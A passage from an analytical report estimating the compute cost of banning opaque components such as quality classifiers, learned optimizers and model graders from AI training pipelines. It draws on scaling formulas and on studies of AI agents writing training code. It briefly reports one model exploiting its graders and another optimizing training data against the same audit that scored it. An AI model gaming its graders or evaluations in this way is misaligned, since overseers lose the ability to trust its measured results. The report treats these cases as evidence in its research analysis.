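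$$e(F) = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{keep}} - \bar{q}_{\text{all}}}{r}$$

Here $\bar{q}_{\text{all}}$ is the average rating before filtering, $\bar{q}_{\text{keep}}$ is the average rating of the text the rule keeps, and $r$ is the share of tokens it removes. If a rule removes 10 percent of the tokens and raises the average from 1.5 to 1.6, its efficiency is 1. A rule that removes 20 percent for the same improvement scores 0.5, and one that removes documents at random scores 0 on average.

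The software tried rules with one or two conditions on measurable properties of a page, at many thresholds. The team then inspected what the leading candidates would remove and keep, and sometimes adjusted a threshold or chose a rule below the top of the list. After applying the chosen rule, the team repeated the search on the remaining documents, and stopped when no candidate was efficient enough to justify removing more text.

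The rules removed 45 percent of the tokens in mathematics, 18 percent in code and 15 percent in other technical subjects, compared with about two thirds in English web text. The team used no quality classifier on the mathematics text afterwards, so readable rules did all of its quality filtering, although a classifier had first been used to select the mathematics pages.

For English text, the team still used a classifier to remove over half of what remained after the search had run out of efficient rules. Short rules evidently missed much of what the team meant by quality. Reflection reports no scaling-ladder result for the rules alone, and quality ratings can't substitute for one, so it is unknown how much compute what the rules missed is worth.

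### A filter that counts words

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, offer a readable replacement for perplexity filtering. Instead of scoring each document with a small language model, the replacement only counts how often each token occurs in the whole collection. If $p(x)$ is a token's share of all tokens, a document of $N$ tokens has the scores

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma = \text{standard deviation of } p(x_i)$$

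The filter drops the documents whose $\mu$ or $\sigma$ is furthest from the median. It relies on ordinary prose mixing common words such as "the" and "is" with rarer words in fairly steady proportions. A page of mostly line breaks has a very high $\mu$, and a page of strange symbols has a very low one. A list of nouns with no sentences tends to have an unusual $\sigma$.

The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the half of a 6-billion-token collection that each filter kept. These are the average scores over 20 benchmarks, scaled so that random guessing gives 0:

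| Filter | Average score | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | None |
| fastText classifier | 7.1 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR (resemblance to books and Wikipedia) | 7.6 | 4 hours |
| Perplexity | 8.2 | 216 GPU-hours |
| Token frequency | 9.2 | 15 minutes |

The formula also beat perplexity filtering with models of 3 billion parameters. These results don't show that counting tokens can replace a good classifier, because all the scores are close to chance and the training runs were tiny by current standards. In Li and colleagues' larger comparison, a fastText classifier did better than perplexity filtering. Seo and colleagues found the reverse, so they may have used a weaker classifier. Filtering also hurt performance on symbolic problems such as arithmetic, where the unfiltered data gave the best score, 13.2 compared with 11.1 for the token-frequency filter.

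A reviewer could predict one of this filter's side effects from the formula. Chinese tokens are rare in a mostly English collection, so Chinese pages get a low $\mu$. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1 percent of the English, the filter marked nearly all of it as outliers. Above 20 percent, it marked Chinese pages no more often than random selection would. The researchers consider this useful because a model learns little from a few pages in another language. A reviewer who disagreed could exempt those pages or calculate the median separately for each language.

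### Three ways to write a legibility rule

These examples satisfy some versions of a legibility rule but not others. The simplest version bans the use of trained weights while the pipeline runs. A second requires every component to be short and readable, and a third requires every component to come with an explanation of why it works. Each version has to exempt the model being trained, which contains trained weights.

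| Component | No trained weights at runtime | Short and readable | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText filter with a very large table of n-gram weights | Banned | Banned, unless looking up entries counts as reading | Banned |
| Optimizer network with a few hundred weights | Banned | Unclear, since it fits on a page but nobody can follow it | Banned |
| Data mixture found by search | Allowed | Allowed if readable rules define the domains | Banned, unless success in small runs counts as an explanation |
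| Searched architecture | Allowed | Allowed if the code is short | Mostly banned |
| Reward model | Banned | Banned | Banned, unless "it predicts people's choices" is enough |
| Dataset already filtered by a network | Allowed | Unclear, since the text is readable but the reasons for choosing it are not | Banned |

A ban on trained weights is the easiest version to enforce, because an inspector can look for files of weights and calls to a model. But trained weights aren't always opaque. To catch faulty text from scanned PDFs, Reflection used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements such as how often lines repeat. The ban would cover this detector, even though a reviewer can understand each measurement and see how much it counts. It would allow a thousand lines of tangled code, however hard they were to follow. It's unclear whether the ban would cover the formula from Zheng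 and colleagues, which has about 60 constants set by training.

Requiring short, readable components comes closer to what a reviewer needs, but length is a poor test of readability. The token-frequency filter uses a table of tens of thousands of numbers, each with an obvious meaning, while none of the few hundred numbers in Celo2's network has one. A better test would be whether a reviewer can predict the component's output for a new input and the effect of changing the component. Beam's individual filter rules, Lu and colleagues' formula and Lion would all pass. A long sequence of such rules would be harder to judge, because each rule acts on what the earlier ones leave.

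The argument for requiring an explanation as well as readability is that a readable component can still behave unexpectedly. Lion saved a lot of compute on photographs but none on a large text collection, and a reviewer reading its formula in advance would have had little reason to expect either result. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sign function adds noise that reduces overfitting, since one of their image models had a higher training error with Lion but did better on new images. That would also fit the text result, because a model that sees most of its data only once has less opportunity to overfit. But this is an interpretation made after the results were known.

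However, requiring explanations would also ban much of the standard transformer, and it could encourage developers to supply plausible explanations that nobody can check. Even Lu and colleagues' formula, the best-explained of these components, would be hard to judge. A mathematical result guarantees that any rule of its general form will keep improving the agent if followed exactly, but PPO has the same guarantee, so the result can't explain why the new formula is better than PPO. A more specific explanation is that the formula keeps the agent exploring. Experiments give this some support, since the agents' choices stayed more varied than with PPO.

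A reasonable compromise would be to require readable components and test their effects, without demanding a theory of why they work. Reviewers could then object to what a component does, and tests would catch some of the unexpected effects that reviewers miss when reading it.

### When the filter is gone but its effect remains

All three versions have to address data that a network has already filtered. A developer could run a quality classifier once, save the documents that pass, and delete the classifier. The pipeline would contain no trained filter, but the model would learn from the same text. A developer who downloads FineWeb-Edu is already in this position, because its makers ran the classifier before publishing the dataset.

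One argument for allowing this is that a frozen dataset can't change between the review and the training run. Reviewers can search it, count its languages and topics, and compare it with the rejected documents if the developer has kept them. They could do much of this with a live classifier's output too, but they would have to repeat the work whenever the classifier ran on new data. But the reasons for keeping or rejecting each document are equally obscure in both cases.

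Extending the rule to the data's origins would close the loophole but cover far more than quality filters. PDFs make up a large part of Beam's training data, and Reflection extracted their text with a neural network that reads images of pages. This network is much easier to check than a quality classifier because a reviewer can compare the extracted text with the original page. A blanket rule would still ban both. The rule could instead cover only networks that decide which documents to keep. Developers would then have to return to the unfiltered crawl and select pages again with readable rules.

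For pretraining, the most important detail of the rule may be whether it covers how a frozen dataset was selected. Quality classifiers have an estimated compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 to 2, among the largest of any opaque component. Developers would lose that gain if the rule covered selection, but keep nearly all of it if the rule allowed frozen datasets.

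## From component gains to a cost for the whole pipeline

A legibility rule would remove every opaque component at once, so the total loss depends on how their separate gains combine. Measuring it directly would require training one large model with the best pipeline available and another with the best readable one. No developer has published such a comparison, so the totals in the following estimate are calculated from the figures for single components, not measured.

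### The gains side by side

Each gain in the table is a component's improvement over the best readable alternative. The first number is a middle estimate, followed by the range in brackets.

| Component | Gain | Largest models in the evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | 1.0 | 350 million parameters | Moderate |
| Quality classifier | 1.5 (1.2 to 2) | About 7 billion | Low |
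| Network that scores examples by their effect on training | 1.05 (1.0 to 1.1) | 1 billion | Low |
| Searched data mixture | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.3) | 1 billion | Low |
| Searched architecture, in training | 1.0 (0.85 to 1.1) | 30 billion | Moderate |
| Searched architecture, when generating text | 1.4 (1.2 to 2) | 8 billion | Low |
| Teacher that picks problems for reinforcement learning | 1.0 (1.0 to 1.2) | No direct comparison | Low |
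| Model grader, on tasks with checkable answers | 1.1 (1.0 to 1.2) | No direct comparison | Low |

Learned curricula for pretraining and neural update rules are missing because their gain for language models is 1.0 on present evidence. The 1.5 for quality classifiers is just a number near the middle of a wide range, yet it matters more than any other entry. The largest controlled runs behind the 1.5 used about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and Beam's pretraining used more than 500 times as much.

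### Adding up the stages

Within one stage of training, gains multiply if each component works equally well with or without the others. A classifier worth 1.5 and a mixture worth 1.1 would together be worth 1.65. Across stages, the extra compute adds up. If stage $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of the unrestricted pipeline's compute, and needs $g_i$ times as much without its opaque components, the legibility tax for the whole pipeline is

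$$T = \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Suppose pretraining takes 60 percent of the compute and has a combined gain of 2.0, while post-training takes 40 percent and has a gain of 1.3. Then $T = 0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 1.3 = 1.72$, so the developer would need 72 percent more compute.

The shares vary widely between developers. Pretraining took over 90 percent of the compute for Olmo 3, and Wen and colleagues put it at over 95 percent of the cost of DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024. Reflection, by contrast, pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type. Leaving out the smaller stages, pretraining took roughly 37 percent of the GPU time and reinforcement learning took 63 percent. With the gains from the example, $T$ would be 1.93 for a pipeline split 90 to 10 and 1.56 for one split like Beam's. As developers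 move compute into reinforcement learning, a ban on data filters matters less and a ban on graders matters more.

The formula also assumes that each stage must match its old result on its own. A developer could instead make up for weaker post-training with a better base model, or the reverse, whichever took less compute. For given gains, $T$ is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Low, middle and high cases

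The three forms of legibility rule would ban very different sets of components. Keeping the split of 60 to 40, the totals are:

| Rule | Low | Middle | High | Component with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trained weights while the pipeline runs | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.18 | Model graders |
| Every component readable, including the selection of data | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.90 | Quality classifiers |
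| Every component readable and explained | 1.12 | 1.52 | 2.75 | Quality classifiers |

Under the runtime ban, a developer could filter the data before training and then delete the classifier, so pretraining would lose almost nothing. The middle case includes only the loss of model graders, a factor of 1.1 on 40 percent of the compute. The high case uses a factor of 1.2 for graders and another 1.2 for a learned teacher. If the ban also covered the method used to select a frozen dataset, the loss would be about as large as under the readability rule.

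The readability rule also removes quality classifiers. In the middle case, losing them accounts for 0.30 of the extra 0.34. The high case uses a factor of 2.0 for losing the classifiers and multiplies it by 1.1 for losing a network that scores examples, which assumes that the two never catch the same bad documents.

Under the explanation rule, the developer would also lose searched mixtures and searched architectures. If generating attempts takes half of the post-training compute, the searched architecture's 1.4-fold speedup makes post-training 1.2 times as fast overall. Multiplying by the graders' factor of 1.1 gives 1.32. The factor for pretraining is $1.5 \times 1.1 = 1.65$. The high case puts every component at the top of its range and assumes no overlap, so 2.75 is closer to a ceiling than to a forecast.

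These totals don't include the loss of quality on open-ended tasks. For Beam, that loss could be up to 19 percentage points in win rate under any of the three rules, which may well matter more to a developer than a tax of 1.04.

The last row also assumes that the explanation rule exempts the standard transformer, whose success nobody can fully explain either. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They extrapolate that switching to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at 2023 compute levels. A rule strict enough to undo that switch would increase the compute needed far more than a ban on all the opaque components together.

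### From extra compute to months of delay

Compute grows quickly, so a developer who needs $T$ times as much can also wait for it. If the compute for a leading model grows by a factor of $G$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln T}{\ln G}$$

With $T = 1.72$ and $G = 5$, $t$ is $0.542/1.609 = 0.34$ years, or about four months. A company that adopts the rule alone falls behind its rivals by $t$. If the rule binds everyone, the whole field reaches a given level later by the same amount.

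The fivefold growth rate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and is its central estimate for frontier language models since 2020. The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, which would put the delay in the example between 3.6 and 4.7 months.

Growth could slow, however. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Leading companies have grown faster than this by raising enough money to take a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, they may hold much more of the world's supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total production. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the delay in the example would be about seven months.

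Algorithmic progress works in the other direction, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given result. A developer's effective compute therefore grows faster than its stock of chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used published results to estimate a gain of about threefold a year. Later estimates run as high as 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. It also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that statistical bias could have inflated the 2024 paper's rate by as much as a factor of nine.

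Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small models to estimate a gain of 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate depends on how much more steeply loss falls with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. When they varied this difference in slope by 25 percent, the total gain for the period ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the recipes and datasets of successive years from 2019 to 2025, using at most $10^{19}$ FLOPs per run. They found a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year. Measured separately, better datasets gave 1.51-fold a year and better model recipes 1.24-fold.

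This table gives the delay in months for the middle case of each rule:

| What grows | $G$ | Runtime ban | Readability rule | Explanation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, at the rate of chip sales | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Training compute | 5 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Training compute and model recipes | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Training compute and threefold algorithmic progress | 15 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
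| Training compute and tenfold algorithmic progress | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

At fivefold growth, the high cases would take 1.2 months under the runtime ban, 4.8 under the readability rule and 7.5 under the explanation rule.

The last two rows probably make the delay look too short. Part of measured algorithmic progress comes from better data, which comes partly from the classifiers that the rule would ban, so a developer under the rule can't count on that kind of progress to catch up. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The series appears to improve its efficiency by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them is a constant factor of 2. $T$ compares two modern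 pipelines, so $G$ should include only improvements on a modern pipeline. A value of $G$ between 5 and 15 seems reasonable, which gives a delay of roughly one to two months for the middle case of the readability rule.

### Do the gains multiply?

The few experiments that changed several things together found a smaller total gain than multiplying the separate gains within a stage would give. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one design choice at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss. SwiGLU reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding token positions by 1.44, and moving the normalization step ahead of each layer by 1.87. Multiplying these factors with those for the remaining changes gives 3.55, but reverting everything together increased the compute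 needed by a factor of only 1.33. The full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7.

The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates what the new engine contributes. But the size of the discount is very uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across several model sizes. Using individual training runs, Gundlach and colleagues get 2.7, which is much closer to the product.

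Patel and Han compare datasets as well as model recipes, at a somewhat larger scale. At $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the change from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a factor of 12.0 in compute, and the change in model recipe was worth 3.7. The product is 44, but a joint gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. They nevertheless describe the two kinds of progress as mostly independent, because the sum of a fixed effect for each dataset and one for each recipe explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Both results can hold, because the compute needed for one more benchmark point changes with the score, so gains that add in points needn't multiply in compute. A legibility tax depends on compute, so the factor of 15 is the more relevant result.

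The logarithm of Patel and Han's joint gain is about 71 percent of the logarithm of the product of the separate gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with LSTMs, the ratio is 67 percent. If the ratio were 70 percent within each stage, the high case would fall from 1.90 to about 1.6 for the readability rule and from 2.75 to about 2.0 for the explanation rule. The middle case for the readability rule wouldn't change, because it contains only one component per stage.

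The direction of the error depends on how researchers measured each component's gain. If two filters remove the same documents, adding either one to an unfiltered dataset gives nearly the full benefit, so multiplying their gains counts that benefit twice. But removing either one from a pipeline that has both does almost no harm, so multiplying those losses would miss the harm from removing both. Most of the data-filtering gains in the table come from adding a component to a readable baseline, so overlap probably makes $T$ too high.

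### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

The estimates also assume that a gain measured on a small model holds for a large one. Ho and colleagues found little sign that new methods had changed how steeply loss falls with compute, and left such changes out of their main model. If the slopes are equal, a gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise it changes steadily. Let the reducible loss be $a_1 C^{b_1}$ with the old recipe and $a_2 C^{b_2}$ with the new one. For a run of the new recipe with compute $C$, the gain is

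$$g(C) = \left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^{1/b_1} C^{\,b_2/b_1 - 1}$$

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern transformers. The power of $C$ is then 0.39, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the factor of 350 for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation.

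Small differences in slope matter over such a wide range of compute. For a transformer with design choices from around 2017, the exponent was −0.089, which the researchers regard as nearly identical to the modern one. Yet by the same formula, the modern version's advantage would roughly double between $10^{16}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOPs. Similarly, if a data filter's curve were 4 percent steeper than that of the best readable rules, a gain of 1.5 at $10^{21}$ FLOPs would become 2.0 at $10^{24}$. If it were 4 percent shallower, the gain would fall to 1.1. An undetected difference in slope could therefore move the estimate across almost the whole range for quality classifiers.

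The gain from filtering may shrink with scale. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on junk, whereas a very large one may learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also means that long runs must repeat more data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that filtering helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until the best choice is no filter. The paper is cited in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Beam's ladder partly fits this trend, since the best share of web text to keep rose with model size. But GneissWeb's lead over FineWeb did not shrink between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and Reflection still chose to discard 55 percent of its English web text. On balance, scale probably lowers the classifier's gain, but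 not all the way to 1.

Post-training may show the opposite trend. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems barely works below a certain model size and probably becomes more valuable above it, though it concedes that no experiment has settled this. If Forethought is right, the post-training share of compute will keep rising, and so will the importance of graders.

The clearest scale-dependent gains so far come from designs that a reviewer can read. Two examples are the transformer and the change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the second had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Mixture-of-experts designs may be a third example. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 2-fold gain from them, compared with 7-fold and 20-fold estimates in work cited by Forethought. The runtime ban and the readability rule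 would allow all three.

### When extra compute can't buy more text

A gain of 1.5 normally means that the readable pipeline could catch up by training a model about 1.2 times as large on about 1.2 times as much text. The extra text may not exist. Reflection already went through Beam's whole collection 1.73 times on average, and through its code 2.3 times. A developer with no more good text has to put all the extra compute into a larger model.

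The consequences follow from a formula fitted in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which gives the loss for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L = \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} + 1.69$$

More parameters shrink the first term but leave the second untouched. Take a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens. Suppose that, without a classifier, the same amount of text taught the model only as much as a smaller number of well-chosen tokens. To reach the old loss, the developer would need:

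| Text is worth | Model size | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 as many tokens | 2.1 times | 1.03 times |
| 1/4 as many tokens | 7 times | 1.75 times |
| 1/8 as many tokens | 126 times | 16 times |
| 1/12 as many tokens | No size is enough | No amount is enough |

The compute column includes only the smaller number of well-chosen tokens, because a developer could, in principle, train less on text from which the model learns so little. If the model were still trained on all 5.5 trillion tokens, compute would rise in proportion to model size, by a factor of 2.1 in the first row.

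Since the estimated gain from classifiers is at most 2, the first row is the realistic one for English web text. Even there, the larger model takes about twice as much compute for every token it generates, both in reinforcement learning and when people use it. $T$ counts only training, so it leaves out the extra compute for users. The lower rows could apply to languages and technical subjects with little good text, where no feasible amount of compute might make up for a poor filter. The formula is only a rough guide, because it was fitted to runs that rarely repeated text. Even so, scarce text increases the compute needed to make up for a ban, and in some subjects a ban could cause a permanent loss of ability.

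### A developer would improve the readable parts

These estimates all use today's readable alternatives, which developers would work to improve under a ban. In tests by Wen and colleagues, tuning alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, and readable data filters may have similar room for improvement.

If better rules recovered half of the classifier's advantage, its gain would fall from 1.5 to 1.25. The middle case for the readability rule would then be 1.19 instead of 1.34, and the delay at fivefold growth would be 1.3 months instead of 2.2. Finding such rules takes time and experiments, so the tax would probably be highest when the readability rule first took effect, then fall unless opaque components improved just as quickly.

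## Pipelines written by AI systems

Nearly all the gains used to estimate the legibility tax come from pipelines that people designed. AI systems that write pipelines could raise the tax by improving the opaque components a rule would ban, or lower it by improving the readable ones that would replace them. Review could also take more effort, because people would have had little part in writing the pipelines.

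### How much of the work AI systems do now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was merging in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. At Google, AI generates 50 percent of new code, according to parent-company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Both companies counted their own code, and neither figure separates code for training pipelines from code for ordinary products.

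The number of lines of code doesn't show who made the decisions. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a closer measure, the share of the company's AI R&D work that Claude leads. In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. Work can count as led by Claude even when people supervise it. Anthropic rated the work with its own models, so these figures are self-reported too.

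METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has provided the main outside check. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

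Employees give much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that those with access to Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Such answers are weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic expects the eightfold figure to overstate the productivity gain.

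People still make the main design decisions. In a reply to METR that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarizes one of METR's conclusions: AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Current pipelines therefore seem to be largely human designs that AI systems help code and test, and the tax on them is probably close to the existing estimates. That could change as agents take over more of the design.

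### What agents change when asked to improve training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. One of its contributions to AI research was to speed up kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Kernels are code that only a specialist could read comfortably, but a reviewer can also check a new kernel by comparing its output with the old one's. The value of such contributions is hard to judge because they are difficult to compare with human effort and published reports favour successes (METR, 2026).

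The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better record, because it is a public contest with a long history of human entries. Contestants train a language model to a fixed loss on eight GPUs as fast as they can, starting from a design with 124 million parameters. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of these records credit an AI agent along with a person:

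| Agent | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Distributed training and the gating of skip connections | Readable code |
| Locus | A kernel that combines steps of the loss calculation | Readable code |
| Aster | How a kernel reads and writes memory | Readable code |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate and a curriculum with short sequences | A readable setting and a choice about how to present the data |

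None of the four added a new trained component. METR rated all four shallow to moderate in originality because they imported or adapted existing ideas, but recent human entries were not very different. The records don't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

Anthropic's test is similar but more controlled. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result is again rewritten code. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. It therefore can't be compared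 with a compute-equivalent gain, but the increase from 3 to 52 on the same test shows how quickly the models have improved at this kind of work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the fullest account of what agents propose, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a method, train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and send it to a separate evaluator.

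The agents proposed 1,601 methods, most of which combined a standard training objective with a data recipe. Of these methods, 56 percent used supervised training on examples and 28 percent used training on pairs of better and worse answers. Nearly all the methods used data from programs or templates, and 74 percent also used answers written by the model being trained. For each of the ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

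In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model trained on its best dataset scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The dataset had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public sources, so one person could read all of it in two weeks at two minutes per example. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for that same audit, so the score may overstate the dataset's quality.

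These cases are poor evidence of whether an agent would add a trained network without being asked. Chen and colleagues did not allow agents to learn from a stronger model or to generate data with a larger one, and 30 minutes of training leaves little time to build a separate network. Some methods did make mild use of trained weights. Training on pairs of answers usually involves a frozen copy of the original model, and so does one common way of keeping a model from losing other abilities. A literal ban on trained weights would cover these copies unless it exempted earlier versions of the model being trained. The best human proposal for reducing deception is a clearer case of an added network. It used a small embedding network, which the rules allowed, to check what position an answer took.

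### Why cheap AI labor could raise the tax

Opaque components take a lot of engineering because someone has to collect labels, train the network, test it, and repeat this when the data changes. DataRater needed a new rating network for each dataset, and Reflection had to keep revising its graders as Beam learned to exploit them. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. With labor that cheap, a developer could maintain a separate classifier for every subject and language. If these were much better than today's classifiers, developers would lose more under a ban.

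But the main objection to VeLO was the compute its meta-training used, and cheap labor doesn't reduce that. Celo2 needed very little compute and still did no better than Muon, so agents would have to find a better design for learned optimizers rather than just build more of the existing ones.

An increase is more plausible for data filters and graders. Reflection's in-house classifier clearly outperformed a public one, so careful work on classifiers can improve results. Agents could do this work for many more kinds of text, although each candidate classifier would still need testing in training runs.

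Improvements that agents find on small models may also disappear on large ones, whether the components involved are opaque or readable. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They recovered 97 percent of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

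### Why it could lower the tax

The same agents could write and test readable substitutes. Most of the progress in the speedrun came from trying known ideas and keeping those that worked, which suggests that this kind of patient work can achieve a lot. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup to shallow and moderate changes. Grouped by origin, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6.

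The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1 percent of speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A readable pipeline that had to make up a factor of 1.5 would need about

$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.01} \approx 41$$

such improvements, or roughly 650 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is just under $100,000, a small sum next to a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOPs, which takes several hundred thousand GPU-hours. The estimate of 16 hours is very uncertain, and progress might stop well before 1.5. The contest also allows changes only to the training approach, whereas most of the tax comes from data filters. Agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun so far, so the calculation shows what human effort might achieve and not what agents can already do.

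The automated researchers provide less direct evidence. Their methods became more complex during each run, and more complex methods tended to score higher. But when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the relationship weakened or reversed. The added parts may contribute little, so simpler versions might do as well. The complexity ratings came from a language model reading descriptions of the methods, so removing parts from the winning methods one at a time would be a stronger test.

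A direct experiment would give agents a pipeline with a quality classifier and ask them to replace the classifier with readable rules that produce an equally good model. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses a similar format for a different purpose. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent receives the training script from one speedrun record and must reproduce the improvement made in the next record, sometimes with a hint.

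### Gains a rule would give up later

The tax depends on how quickly the two kinds of component improve relative to each other. Suppose opaque components become better by a fraction $a$ each year and readable ones by a fraction $b$. A tax of $T_0$ today becomes

$$T(t) = T_0\left(\frac{1+a}{1+b}\right)^t$$

after $t$ years. If the tax on pretraining starts at 1.5, and opaque components improve by 30 percent a year while readable ones improve by 20, it reaches 1.9 after three years. With the two rates exchanged, it falls to 1.2. A developer who complied in the first case would lose gains that no measurement of today's components can detect.

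If AI doubled the speed of research on both kinds, the same change would take half as long. No experiment has shown which kind benefits more from AI labor. A fall seems slightly more likely at first, because the neglected readable filters probably still have easy improvements left, but those could run out once agents have tried the obvious rules.

### Reviewer time and delay

A compute figure leaves out the work of the people who review the pipeline. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. *When AI builds itself* explains this with Amdahl's law, which states that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

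The law also implies that the same amount of added review lengthens development by a larger percentage as everything else gets faster. Suppose review takes 10 percent of the time needed to develop a pipeline, and a legibility rule doubles it. Without AI, the rule makes development take 10 percent longer. If AI makes all the other work five times as fast, development without the rule takes $0.10 + 0.90/5 = 0.28$ of the original time. The rule raises this to 0.38, an increase of 36 percent.

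Stopping work for each review would also put a developer further behind every year, whereas a fixed compute tax leaves it a constant number of months behind. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week halt is equivalent to a tax of about 1.06. Four halts a year are equivalent to a tax of 1.28 after one year, not far below the middle estimate for the readability rule, and 1.64 after two. Developers could avoid most of this delay by reviewing components while other experiments continue and halting only before a large run.

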